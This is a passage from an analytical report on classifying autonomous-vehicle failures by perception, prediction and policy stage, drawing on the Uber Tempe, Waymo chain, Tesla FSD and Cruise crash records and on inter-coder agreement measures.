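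The last fault was in how the software responded. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it placed the pedestrian in the car's path and registered an emergency. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact, moving at 19.3 metres a second. To stop in that distance, it had to decelerate at v²/2d = 19.3²/44, or about 8.5 m/s², but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². When a stop required more than the cap allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the cap still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even though braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

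The answers to the eight questions are unusually complete. The sensors registered her and the system detected her, so questions 1 and 2 get a "yes". Questions 3, 5 and 6 get a "no". Question 4 is harder to answer because the system tracked her up to the crash but discarded her history each time it changed her label. "No" is the better answer, because the later stages could not use that history. Question 7 is coded "cannot be determined" for the last fifth of a second, because the NTSB found that a communication delay left it unclear whether the final slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel. Nobody gave remote assistance.

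*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) offers a useful second label for each oddity in a log: source fault, propagated effect, compensatory response or incidental anomaly. In Tempe, the changing classification of the pedestrian was a source fault, and the forecasts that treated her as stationary were largely its propagated effect. The plan to steer around her was a compensatory response. The drop in speed from 45 to 44 mph was incidental. It looks like a reaction to her, but the car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection.

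### Which corrections would have saved her

If the software had classified her as a pedestrian from the start and kept that label, it would have retained her tracking history and could have forecast the crossing from her speed. Perception therefore probably passes the counterfactual test. Prediction passes more clearly, because a correct forecast of her path 5.6 seconds before impact would have given the car about 107 metres to stop.

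The missing crossing goal probably fails the test on its own, because adding it alone would have left the forecasts unchanged. Uber's later software assigns that goal to objects it has classified as pedestrians, and the old software never classified her as one.

Whether the braking rules were at fault is harder to judge. Tempe police measured the car's braking at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate a car doing 19.3 metres a second stops in just under 21 metres, which leaves barely a metre to spare and no time for the brakes to build up force. But the car didn't have to stop completely if slowing gave her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, and found that it would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors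 and had an interest in the result. Even so, prompt hard braking would very likely have reduced the harm and may well have prevented the crash.

Uber also reran the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version retained tracking history, no longer suppressed braking and contained other changes. Because several stages changed at once, the rerun is weak evidence about any single stage.

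The NTSB's official probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not any of these faults. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. That is a reasonable answer to the board's question, since the operator was the main safeguard in a test car. But a coder who copied the probable cause would record a human failure and omit the evidence in the log. The best code for the software is a mixed failure, combining a perception gap, a prediction error and a policy error.

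### Where coding goes wrong

The company supplies the explanation of what failed. Even in Tempe, Uber provided the data summary and the playback, and its chief of staff was one of three people named in the board's vehicle automation group. Investigators could compare the car's speed and movement with data from Volvo's own recording modules, but they had no independent way to check how the system had classified what it detected. Recall reports depend even more on the company, which writes the whole explanation.

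One precaution is to hide the stated cause from at least one investigator. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues did this in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), using a team of AI agents to diagnose 12 past incidents on Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. They removed the human reporter's theory from the incident ticket and gave it to only one agent. In one incident, a truck had driven onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a drop. The reporter blamed the speed control, but a brief burst of speed had switched off the search for undrivable ground. An agent working alone that had read the reporter's theory based all three of its explanations on it, while an agent that hadn't read it found the real fault. But in another incident, only the agent that had the reporter's theory reached the right answer. The company's explanation should therefore stay in the file as one hypothesis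 among several.

Once a coder knows that someone died, hindsight makes every earlier irregularity in the log look like a warning. The NTSB guarded against this when it judged the operator. The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then coming out of a curve, where even an attentive driver might not have been looking her way. The board therefore judged the operator mainly on the period starting 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road ahead was straight. Coders can treat software the same way by writing down what information it had at each moment before they judge its response. They should also consider what harm the opposite choice could have caused. Uber's pause before braking was meant to prevent violent braking for hazards that didn't exist, which can also cause crashes, though the pause looks indefensible in light of this one.

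*ACAV* (2024) tested an automatic tool on recordings of simulated accidents with injected faults. The tool found about 96% of the prediction faults but only 83% of the planning faults, and a planning fault often showed up as two or three linked events at once. If a coding sheet has room for only one cause, the coder has to pick one of these events. It is better to allow several codes and to name a primary one only if the counterfactual test separates them.

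When one trained component both forecasts other road users' movements and chooses the car's path, as Waymo's decoder does, questions 5 and 6 may not have separate answers, and the accurate code is "prediction or policy, not separable". For a network that goes straight from camera images to a path, even the perception questions may not apply. *CorrectAD* (2025) sorts the collisions of such systems by whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused them. This provides less information about the software, but it can still reveal a blind spot, because a network that keeps failing in the same kind of scene has one even if nobody can locate it inside the network.

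### Two coders and a measure of agreement

Two people should code every file separately, from the same written definitions, and compare their results only afterwards. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who guessed would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. In an example with invented figures, two coders sort 50 failures by primary cause.

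| Coder A (down), coder B (across) | Perception | Prediction | Policy | Cannot be determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Prediction | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Cannot be determined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 50 |

The two coders agree in the 12 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 33 cases on the diagonal, so pₒ = 33/50 = 0.66. Chance agreement is the product of the coders' totals for each code, summed across codes and divided by 50²: (18×15 + 9×9 + 13×12 + 10×14) / 2,500 ≈ 0.26. Kappa is (0.66 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

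The table is more useful than the single number. Coder B chose "cannot be determined" in six cases where coder A named a stage, while A chose it in only two cases where B named one. B wants more evidence before naming a stage, so the two coders should agree on how much inference the definitions allow, then recode the cases.

Agreement between real experts can be much lower. Seegers and colleagues asked two Volvo engineers, who could see the known fix, whether any of the AI agents' top three explanations identified the defect. One engineer accepted an explanation in 9 of the 12 incidents and the other in 4. They gave the same verdict on 7 incidents, which by the formula above is a kappa of about 0.29. (Their ratings on a five-point scale gave 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.) The second engineer accepted nothing that the first rejected, so much of the gap was a difference in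 strictness. Outsiders coding robotaxi failures have no known fix to compare with and should expect at least as much disagreement.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they both believe a company's mistaken explanation. The risk grows if the coders are language models with similar training. In *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025), four models sorted crash narratives by whether the crash was related to an intersection, and pairs of models agreed 94.3% of the time on average. Where human experts disagreed with the labels taken from the reports' structured fields, the models often matched the experts, which is a good reason to read the narratives as well as those fields. But deciding whether a crash was related to an intersection is far easier than deciding which stage of a driving system failed.

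### Sorting failures automatically

Some researchers derive their categories from the data. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, grouped California's 2023 disengagement descriptions by wording, then labelled each group by hand. This kind of method can only capture what companies chose to write in their descriptions.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) used video instead. A vision-language model proposed a cause for each failure from its video, and a second model grouped the causes into named types. On a set of kitchen-robot failures that experts had already sorted, the method recovered all eight of the experts' types and assigned individual failures to types with an F1 score of 85.5% (a measure that combines missed and mistaken assignments). The proposed causes were less reliable, matching the experts'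 reasons in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones, according to a model used as a judge.

The driving analysis used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers, because no public set of failure logs from automated vehicles was available. The resulting types included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes. Any stage of a driving system could produce each of these kinds of crash. In the kitchen-robot analysis, the model also received the robot's plan, which let it separate bad plans from bad execution. Neither dashcam video nor a bystander's video of a robotaxi contains anything equivalent.

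Such groupings can be useful even without a proven cause. Gupta and colleagues used them to choose extra training data for an indoor robot, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same amount of data evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%. The researchers caution that the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations, and that there can be more than one sensible way to group the same failures.

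The haulage-truck study went furthest towards diagnosis, because its agents had the vehicle recordings and the source code. Their top three explanations identified the faulty file in 10 of 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent, but the median cost per incident was $8.69 rather than $0.94. Even with full access, in three incidents the agents found the right file or module but gave an explanation that neither engineer accepted.

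### Modelling perception and policy together

A coding sheet treats failures one at a time, whereas Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, calculated how perception and policy failures combine over thousands of hours of driving. In their model, a car moves at random between open road and intersections, between high and low speed, and into and out of hazards that require braking. It may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or miss it, and then respond well or badly. They took the driving pattern from recordings of human drivers and assumed a range of failure rates.

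The probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.001 with a perfect policy and a perception system that overlooked one hazard in 1,000. It was 0.012 with perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is most sensitive to policy.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed values. The perception figure is a probability per hazard and the policy figure is a rate over time, so the two aren't directly comparable. Popov and colleagues also describe their perception figures as probably very optimistic. In the model, overlooking ten times as many hazards made an accident roughly ten times as likely. If that proportion held, a perception system that overlooked one hazard in 100 would be about as dangerous as the worse of their two policy settings. Finding out which assumption is closer to the truth for a company's cars would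 require that company's own logs.

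## Things the system did not recognise

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's robotaxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times. Nobody was hurt, but federal investigators wanted to know why cars with so many sensors had hit them. NHTSA noted in its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

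### Sixteen collisions with chains and gates

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24016, on 13 May 2024 after 22 reports of unexpected driving, and had 31 reports ten days later. Besides collisions with barriers, the reports described robotaxis hitting parked vehicles, driving in opposing lanes and entering construction zones.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), seven of the listed events were collisions with chains or gates between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more that happened between 28 February and 11 December 2024. At least one of those nine happened almost three months before NHTSA wrote its list, but the agency had not identified it.

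Waymo wrote that when the investigation began, it had already identified such barriers as "an area for improvement" and was updating its software. The last of these updates was released on 7 November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened between those dates, so that car may or may not have had the new software. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 1 May 2025, and the recall report is dated 12 May. The recall covers 1,212 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

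The pattern began 23 months before the main fix and 29 months before the recall. Anyone who relied only on recall reports would have learned of it more than four months after Waymo finished the repair.

NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action. By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Those totals cover every type of behaviour in the investigation, not just collisions with barriers.

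In Waymo's public reply, a spokesperson told The Robot Report that the company provided more than 250,000 paid trips a week and had reduced injuries over tens of millions of miles. That may well be true, but a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle one kind of object badly.

### Does the wording support a perception label?

Waymo's recall report attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system "responded to the detection". Taken literally, both phrases mean that the system detected something. The first could cover a late detection, a wrong position or a wrong identity, such as a chain mistaken for a hanging branch, all of which would be perception gaps. The second describes a policy error. Waymo doesn't say how many of the 16 collisions belong under each, and the entry for the cause is "NR" (not reported).

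In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), sent 11 months before the recall, NHTSA asked for the causes, failure mechanisms and failure modes of each behaviour. The recall report contains none of them. Waymo used similar wording in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which attributes driving into freeway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

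The more detailed crash reports suggest that the recall combines different failures. The earliest of the 16 crashes is almost certainly the one described in Waymo's *Report 30270-4363* (2022), in a Phoenix car park. The car "initially slowed for the arm but then proceeded forward" and pushed a barrier arm open at a recorded 11 miles an hour. It had evidently detected something. It may then have stopped detecting the arm, predicted that the arm would rise or treated the path as clear, and the report is consistent with all three. Waymo's *Report 30270-6561* describes a car that drove through a closing automatic gate at a Phoenix high school in October 2023 and hit it with its side mirror and sensors. A failure to predict the gate's movement would explain that crash at least as well as a failure to detect the gate.

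The collisions with chains look different because the accounts of them mention no slowing, stopping or yielding beforehand. In Waymo's *Report 30270-5318*, a car leaving a San Francisco car park in March 2023 drove into a chain strung between a road sign and a temporary pole, and the sign fell over. *Report 30270-6838* and *Report 30270-7729* describe cars in Tempe and Santa Monica that hit chains closing off sections of car parks. *Report 30270-7936* describes a car that hit a chain at the entrance to an Arizona State University car park in May 2024. Two of the four collisions happened in the morning, so darkness can't fully explain them.

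The chains are therefore best coded as "perception gap, inferred" and the gates as "cannot be determined", so the recall shouldn't get a single label. The code for the chains is still uncertain because it is inferred from what the narratives leave out, and a car may have slowed down without Waymo mentioning it.

A stored map could also have contributed. NHTSA asked how Waymo handled traffic control devices that someone had moved after the company mapped an area, and for this purpose it counted chains and gates on private property as such devices. If the map shows an open driveway and an attendant hangs a chain across it every evening, the software has to give a few weak sensor readings more weight than the map to avoid the chain. The error could be in perception or in planning, depending on where the software combines the map with the sensor readings.

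Chain collisions continued after the repair. In April 2025, when the new software had been in every car for more than three months, one robotaxi hit a metal chain in Tempe (Waymo, *Report 30270-10631*, 2025) and another hit a chain in Phoenix (Waymo, *Report 30270-11297*, 2025). Waymo learned of the damage to the Phoenix chain only on 26 June, after it had filed the recall. The same month as the two collisions, a car in San Francisco hit a cord that was draped across the road and tied to a plastic chair (Waymo, *Report 30270-10602*). The cord was neither a chain nor a gate, but it was also thin and hung in the air, so this single case is weak evidence that the car had difficulty with the shape rather than with chains specifically.

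By contrast, the car in a November 2025 collision in Atlanta plainly detected the gate. Waymo's *Report 30270-13090* describes the car stopping for the closed gate and then creeping forward as the gate swung open towards it.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's largest investigation into missed objects concerns consumer cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The agency opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that the investigation covers about 2.4 million cars.

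By 18 March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. That day NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars, with six more recent incidents to examine. None of the nine crashes involved a robotaxi. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) limits the investigation to FSD Beta and FSD Supervised, which it calls a partial automation system. Tesla's robotaxis also rely on cameras alone, so fog and glare are a problem for them too, but this investigation provides no evidence of how they perform in those conditions.

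FSD missed things on the road and did not detect when its cameras were impaired. NHTSA's closing summary for PE24031 describes additional crashes, found in Tesla's responses, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency's main concern, however, is the degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when conditions have impaired the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla developed it when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact.

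The agency changed its description of the problem accordingly. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, and by 2026 a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The newer wording is close to the definition of a learned blind spot, in which the missing signal of uncertainty matters as much as the error. A driver who gets no warning has little reason to take over. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so its software would have to slow down or stop by itself, which it can do only if it detects the problem.

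The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to NHTSA's opening summary for EA26002, Tesla's analysis found that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine incidents, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. Nine may be an undercount, as Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

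In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for information that rarely appears in public files. It requested the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of Tesla's software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and the number of examples in each set that showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for correct detections, misses and false alarms, and the score at which the software reacts. These questions make sense only if the software is a trained classifier, so the letter is better evidence than most recall reports that the suspected part was learned.

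NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether efforts to reduce unnecessary braking had caused more misses. Reducing false alarms can increase misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that visibility is poor in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. About two alerts in three are false, so drivers would soon ignore them. If engineers raise the threshold until only 0.2% of good minutes trigger an alert, false alerts fall to about 20. But if the detector then catches only 70% of the bad minutes, misses rise from 5 to 30.

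Tesla has been far more confident in public. NHTSA's letter quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the loss of performance caused by glare. The name suggests that the network works from raw sensor readings instead of processed images. If so, it could help with glare, but it would help less with fog, which scatters light before it reaches the camera.

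The agency also demanded material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what those limits are. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. An engineering analysis is the last investigative stage, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In early December, EA26002 appeared to be still open, with no recall announced.

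### Why trained detectors miss such things

A network gets better at recognising objects that appear often in its training data. Cars and pedestrians appear in almost any recording of city traffic, but a chain across a driveway is rare and takes up only a few pixels. Developers can add artificial examples, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that training on synthetic data can worsen performance on real roads. The problem can also be hard to see in overall accuracy figures. A detector that finds 99% of 100,000 ordinary objects and none of 50 chains still has a hit rate of 98.95%.

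Thin objects are hard for lidar to detect as well. A lidar scans in lines, and the gap between neighbouring lines grows with distance. If the lines are 0.2 degrees apart, an assumed figure, not Waymo's, the gap is about 7 centimetres at 20 metres and 2 centimetres at 6 metres. A taut chain one centimetre thick could fall between two lines for much of the car's approach. A sagging chain would cross several lines but return only a few points from each. Software that discards isolated points to keep the car from braking for raindrops or exhaust fumes might discard the chain too.

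But thinness can't be the whole explanation, because the cars were moving slowly, at recorded speeds of 2 to 5 miles an hour in the six chain collisions described above. By the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a car doing 5 miles an hour on dry asphalt needs about 2.6 metres to stop comfortably, and one doing 10 needs about 6. Even a late detection should have left enough room to stop. Either the software failed to register the chain at very close range, or it registered something and didn't treat it as an obstacle. This is another reason to take Waymo's phrase about "the manner in which the object was detected" seriously.

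Detectors also have no label for some objects. Those in the NIST experiments were all trained on MS COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Its 80 object categories include stop signs and fire hydrants but no chains, gates or barriers. A detector trained only on those categories will either mislabel a chain or leave it out, however good the picture. Robotaxi companies choose their own categories and can add a general one for obstacles, but they still have to decide what belongs in it. For example, the car should stop for a chain hanging in front of it but not for a plastic bag.

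Glare and fog remove information before the network receives the image. Glare can turn part of the image pure white, and fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background. More training helps a network use the information that remains, but it can't restore what the camera didn't record.

The detector's confidence score may not reveal any of this. A network trained to sort objects into known categories can assign a high score to the wrong category when an object is unfamiliar, and it assigns no score to an object it misses altogether.

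### What laboratory tests add

The NIST study tests degraded images more directly. Vassilev and colleagues ran five open camera-based detectors on a simulated drive towards a stop sign, varying the weather, the sun's height and how much of the sign was hidden. They counted perception as adequate if the detectors' average score for the sign stayed above a threshold while the car still had room to stop. Fog and low sun lowered performance, and partly hidden signs made the detectors less consistent. Combining obstruction with bad weather lowered performance further, and all these effects grew with distance. The team then checked the results qualitatively against recordings from a real test vehicle.

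The study measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of the five detectors' scores, which can't reveal an object that all five miss. If the detectors score a sign at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, a clear disagreement. If all five miss the sign, every score is 0 and so is the standard deviation, just as on an empty road. The detectors could easily share a gap like this because they all learned from the same photographs. Running several detectors is therefore a good way to find only those objects that some of them detect.

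Nascimento and colleagues simulated the consequences of such errors rather than testing the detectors themselves. Both single missed objects and whole blind regions raised the odds of a collision. The researchers also describe a strange error that occurred when an insect landed on a car's rear camera. The software that builds an all-round view displayed a giant fly blocking the surroundings.

Neither experiment gives a failure rate for robotaxis. NIST tested one kind of object, so its results don't show how well detectors find children, pedestrians at dusk or a fire engine with its lights flashing. The detectors were general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, and the São Paulo team's simulation used no real sensors.

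Unlike the models in the NIST study, commercial systems follow objects over time, and they train on far more driving data. Waymo and Zoox also combine cameras with lidar, radar and a detailed map. A permanent stop sign may already be on the map, but a temporary sign at roadworks probably isn't, and the car still has to read it with a camera. Lidar may still work when low sun blinds a camera, so the study's results on glare and fog apply better to Tesla's camera-only cars than to Waymo's. The study's percentages don't apply even to Tesla, because it trains its own networks on its own recordings.

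The results on rare and unlabelled objects probably apply more widely. Lidar and radar give a car more chances to register a chain, but trained software still has to classify a few points as an obstacle or not. Waymo's cars had cameras, lidar and radar when they drove into the chains.

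## Road users seen, then lost or wrongly predicted

A robotaxi can have the right information about a road user, then lose it or predict the wrong movement from it. This differs from failing to detect an object, as the robotaxis that drove into chains may have done, and from choosing a bad action. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had identified her correctly 38 seconds before it hit her.

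### The Cruise crash, second by second

The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, which concerns Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the attached technical analysis. Cruise hired both firms. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and large parts of its chapters are redacted. Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from the two parts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both parts present Cruise as favourably as possible.

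At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event | System's response |
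|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Slowing for the light | The woman is walking on the pavement | Identifies her as a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | 5.5 to 13.5 | She enters the crosswalk and crosses the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time; accelerates |
| −4.8 | About 15 | She is about to stop in the Nissan's lane | Forecasts paths for her and the Nissan that could collide, but does not consider a collision |
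| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Still tracks her as a pedestrian |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The Nissan is carrying her | Drops her track; identifies her only intermittently from here on |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan | Accelerates gently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.3 | | | Identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
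| −0.25 | 19.1 | | Brakes and steers right because the space ahead is occupied |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops | |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | It moves off and drags her | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | | | Detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops about 20 feet further on | |

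Until the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's information about her was correct, and so was its deep-learning model's forecast that she would leave the robotaxi's lane in time. Koopman objects to how the car used that forecast. It more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. That would be a policy error, and there is evidence for his concern beyond this crash. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise's caution around pedestrians, PE23-018, based on two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

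The next error is harder to classify, though "prediction error" is the best code. The system checked whether the woman or the Nissan would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would get in each other's way. When the first collision happened, it was still predicting that neither would enter the robotaxi's lane. That prediction was wrong, even though each road user's path had looked reasonable on its own.

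The loss of tracking was a perception gap. The woman remained at least partly in view, but the system could no longer follow her consistently as she rolled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. The robotaxi eventually braked for an obstacle it had not identified. Koopman calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" and argues that a system should keep accounting for a person whom another car has just hit a few feet away.

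Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The system apparently worked as designed but could not handle the situation.

### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided hitting the woman if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane. At 18.4 miles an hour (8.2 metres a second), a stop lasting about 1.15 seconds covers some 4.7 metres. She was 6.55 metres away, which leaves 1.8 metres, or about 0.2 seconds of travel, for the brakes to respond. The software would have had no time to detect her and decide to brake. Koopman is right that the car could physically have stopped, but no real system could be expected to do so by reacting only to her landing. Braking a little later would still have reduced the force of the impact.

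The robotaxi had a much better chance two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit the woman. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was then about 23 metres from the point where it would later hit her, and it needed only about 6 metres to stop. Yet Exponent's summary states that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the first impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds, which leaves about 2.1 seconds in which the system could have reacted in time. The redacted pages may contain an explanation.

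Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumes people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions. This is a fair point about human drivers, but as Koopman complains, Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts the robotaxi's acceleration because a computer had predicted a clear lane, then excuses the late braking because a human would have been no faster. To diagnose a blind spot, an investigator needs to ask what the system could have done with the information it had.

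Cruise employees described the event as something nobody could reasonably have planned for, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". It is unusual for a pedestrian to be thrown from one lane into another, but Koopman points out that the woman might have noticed the Nissan and run back into the robotaxi's lane, which would have created the same danger without a first collision. A system that recognised the risk to her could have slowed down in either case.

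(Exponent's timings also need some care. Its summary puts the Nissan's brake lights about 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the woman, but the detailed chapter puts them 0.1 seconds after she separated from it, which is about 1.7 seconds later. The detailed chapter is more reliable because it ties the lights to specific video frames. The difference matters to anyone who wants to count the lights as an early warning.)

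### Why the robotaxi drove on

The robotaxi's collision software had to locate the impact before it could choose a response, and it did so using the positions of tracked objects just before contact. By then the woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the collision as a side impact.

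Cruise's software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but it classified this one as a side impact and ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane, out of traffic. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its stored map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. The car moved off after being stationary for about a twentieth of a second.

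Two errors pass the counterfactual test here. The software got the woman's position wrong, which led to the dragging. If it had located her correctly, it would have ordered an emergency stop. If the map had been correct, the robotaxi would already have been in an acceptable place, and probably would have stayed there. The software also lost her classification, but correcting that alone would have changed nothing, because after a collision it treated every object as a vulnerable road user unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large.

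The rule that let the car move was also at fault. Remote assistance connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already pulling over. One agent recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV". The car had not waited for that agent's judgement, and Koopman argues that it should have needed permission to move after hitting what was probably a person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same argument and adds that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) trace the incident to perception, decision-making, human oversight and the company's management, which fits the evidence better than any single code.

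The software never recognized that a person was under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body resisted its movement, which made a wheel spin, and the software eventually registered the mismatch in wheel rotation as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the robotaxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

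### What the recall covered, and what Cruise disclosed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) for this crash, recall 23E-086, covers 950 units of its driving system, with affected software dating back to October 2021. The defect may make the car pull over after a collision when it should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground. Cruise describes the dragging as "pulling the individual forward". It fixed the defect by updating the collision software, and says the car would have remained stationary with the update.

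But the robotaxi would still have hit her. The recall report describes only the last stage of the failure. It leaves out the earlier stages that led to it, including the lost track, the failure to anticipate the first collision and the mislabelled map.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower. One crash isn't enough to show which rate is right, but it fits the higher one better. Even the lower rate would be a concern for a large fleet. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's was in 2025, would have one such collision every five to fifty weeks at Cruise's estimated rates.

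Cruise's incomplete disclosure was a human failure, separate from the driving system's. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played or tried to play a full video at the briefings but didn't point out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video at three of them. Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it didn't interview any of them.

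### The bus that hid its own front

On 23 March 2023, six months before the pedestrian crash, another Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. Nobody was hurt. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) for the collision, recall 23E-029, describes an unusually clear prediction error.

A Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus that had pulled out from a stop ahead of it. The system detected the bus's two joined sections as it pulled out, but the rear section hid the front as the bus moved into the lane. When the bus slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the robotaxi braked too late. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the impact at about 10 miles an hour and describes the bus's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable".

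The rear section of the bus was in plain view and slowing down. The software's forecast was wrong because it gave more weight to the front section, which it could no longer see, and its information about that section was out of date. Information about the front is often useful, because when the front of a bus starts to turn, the rear soon follows, and a system that modelled only the rear would not predict the turn.

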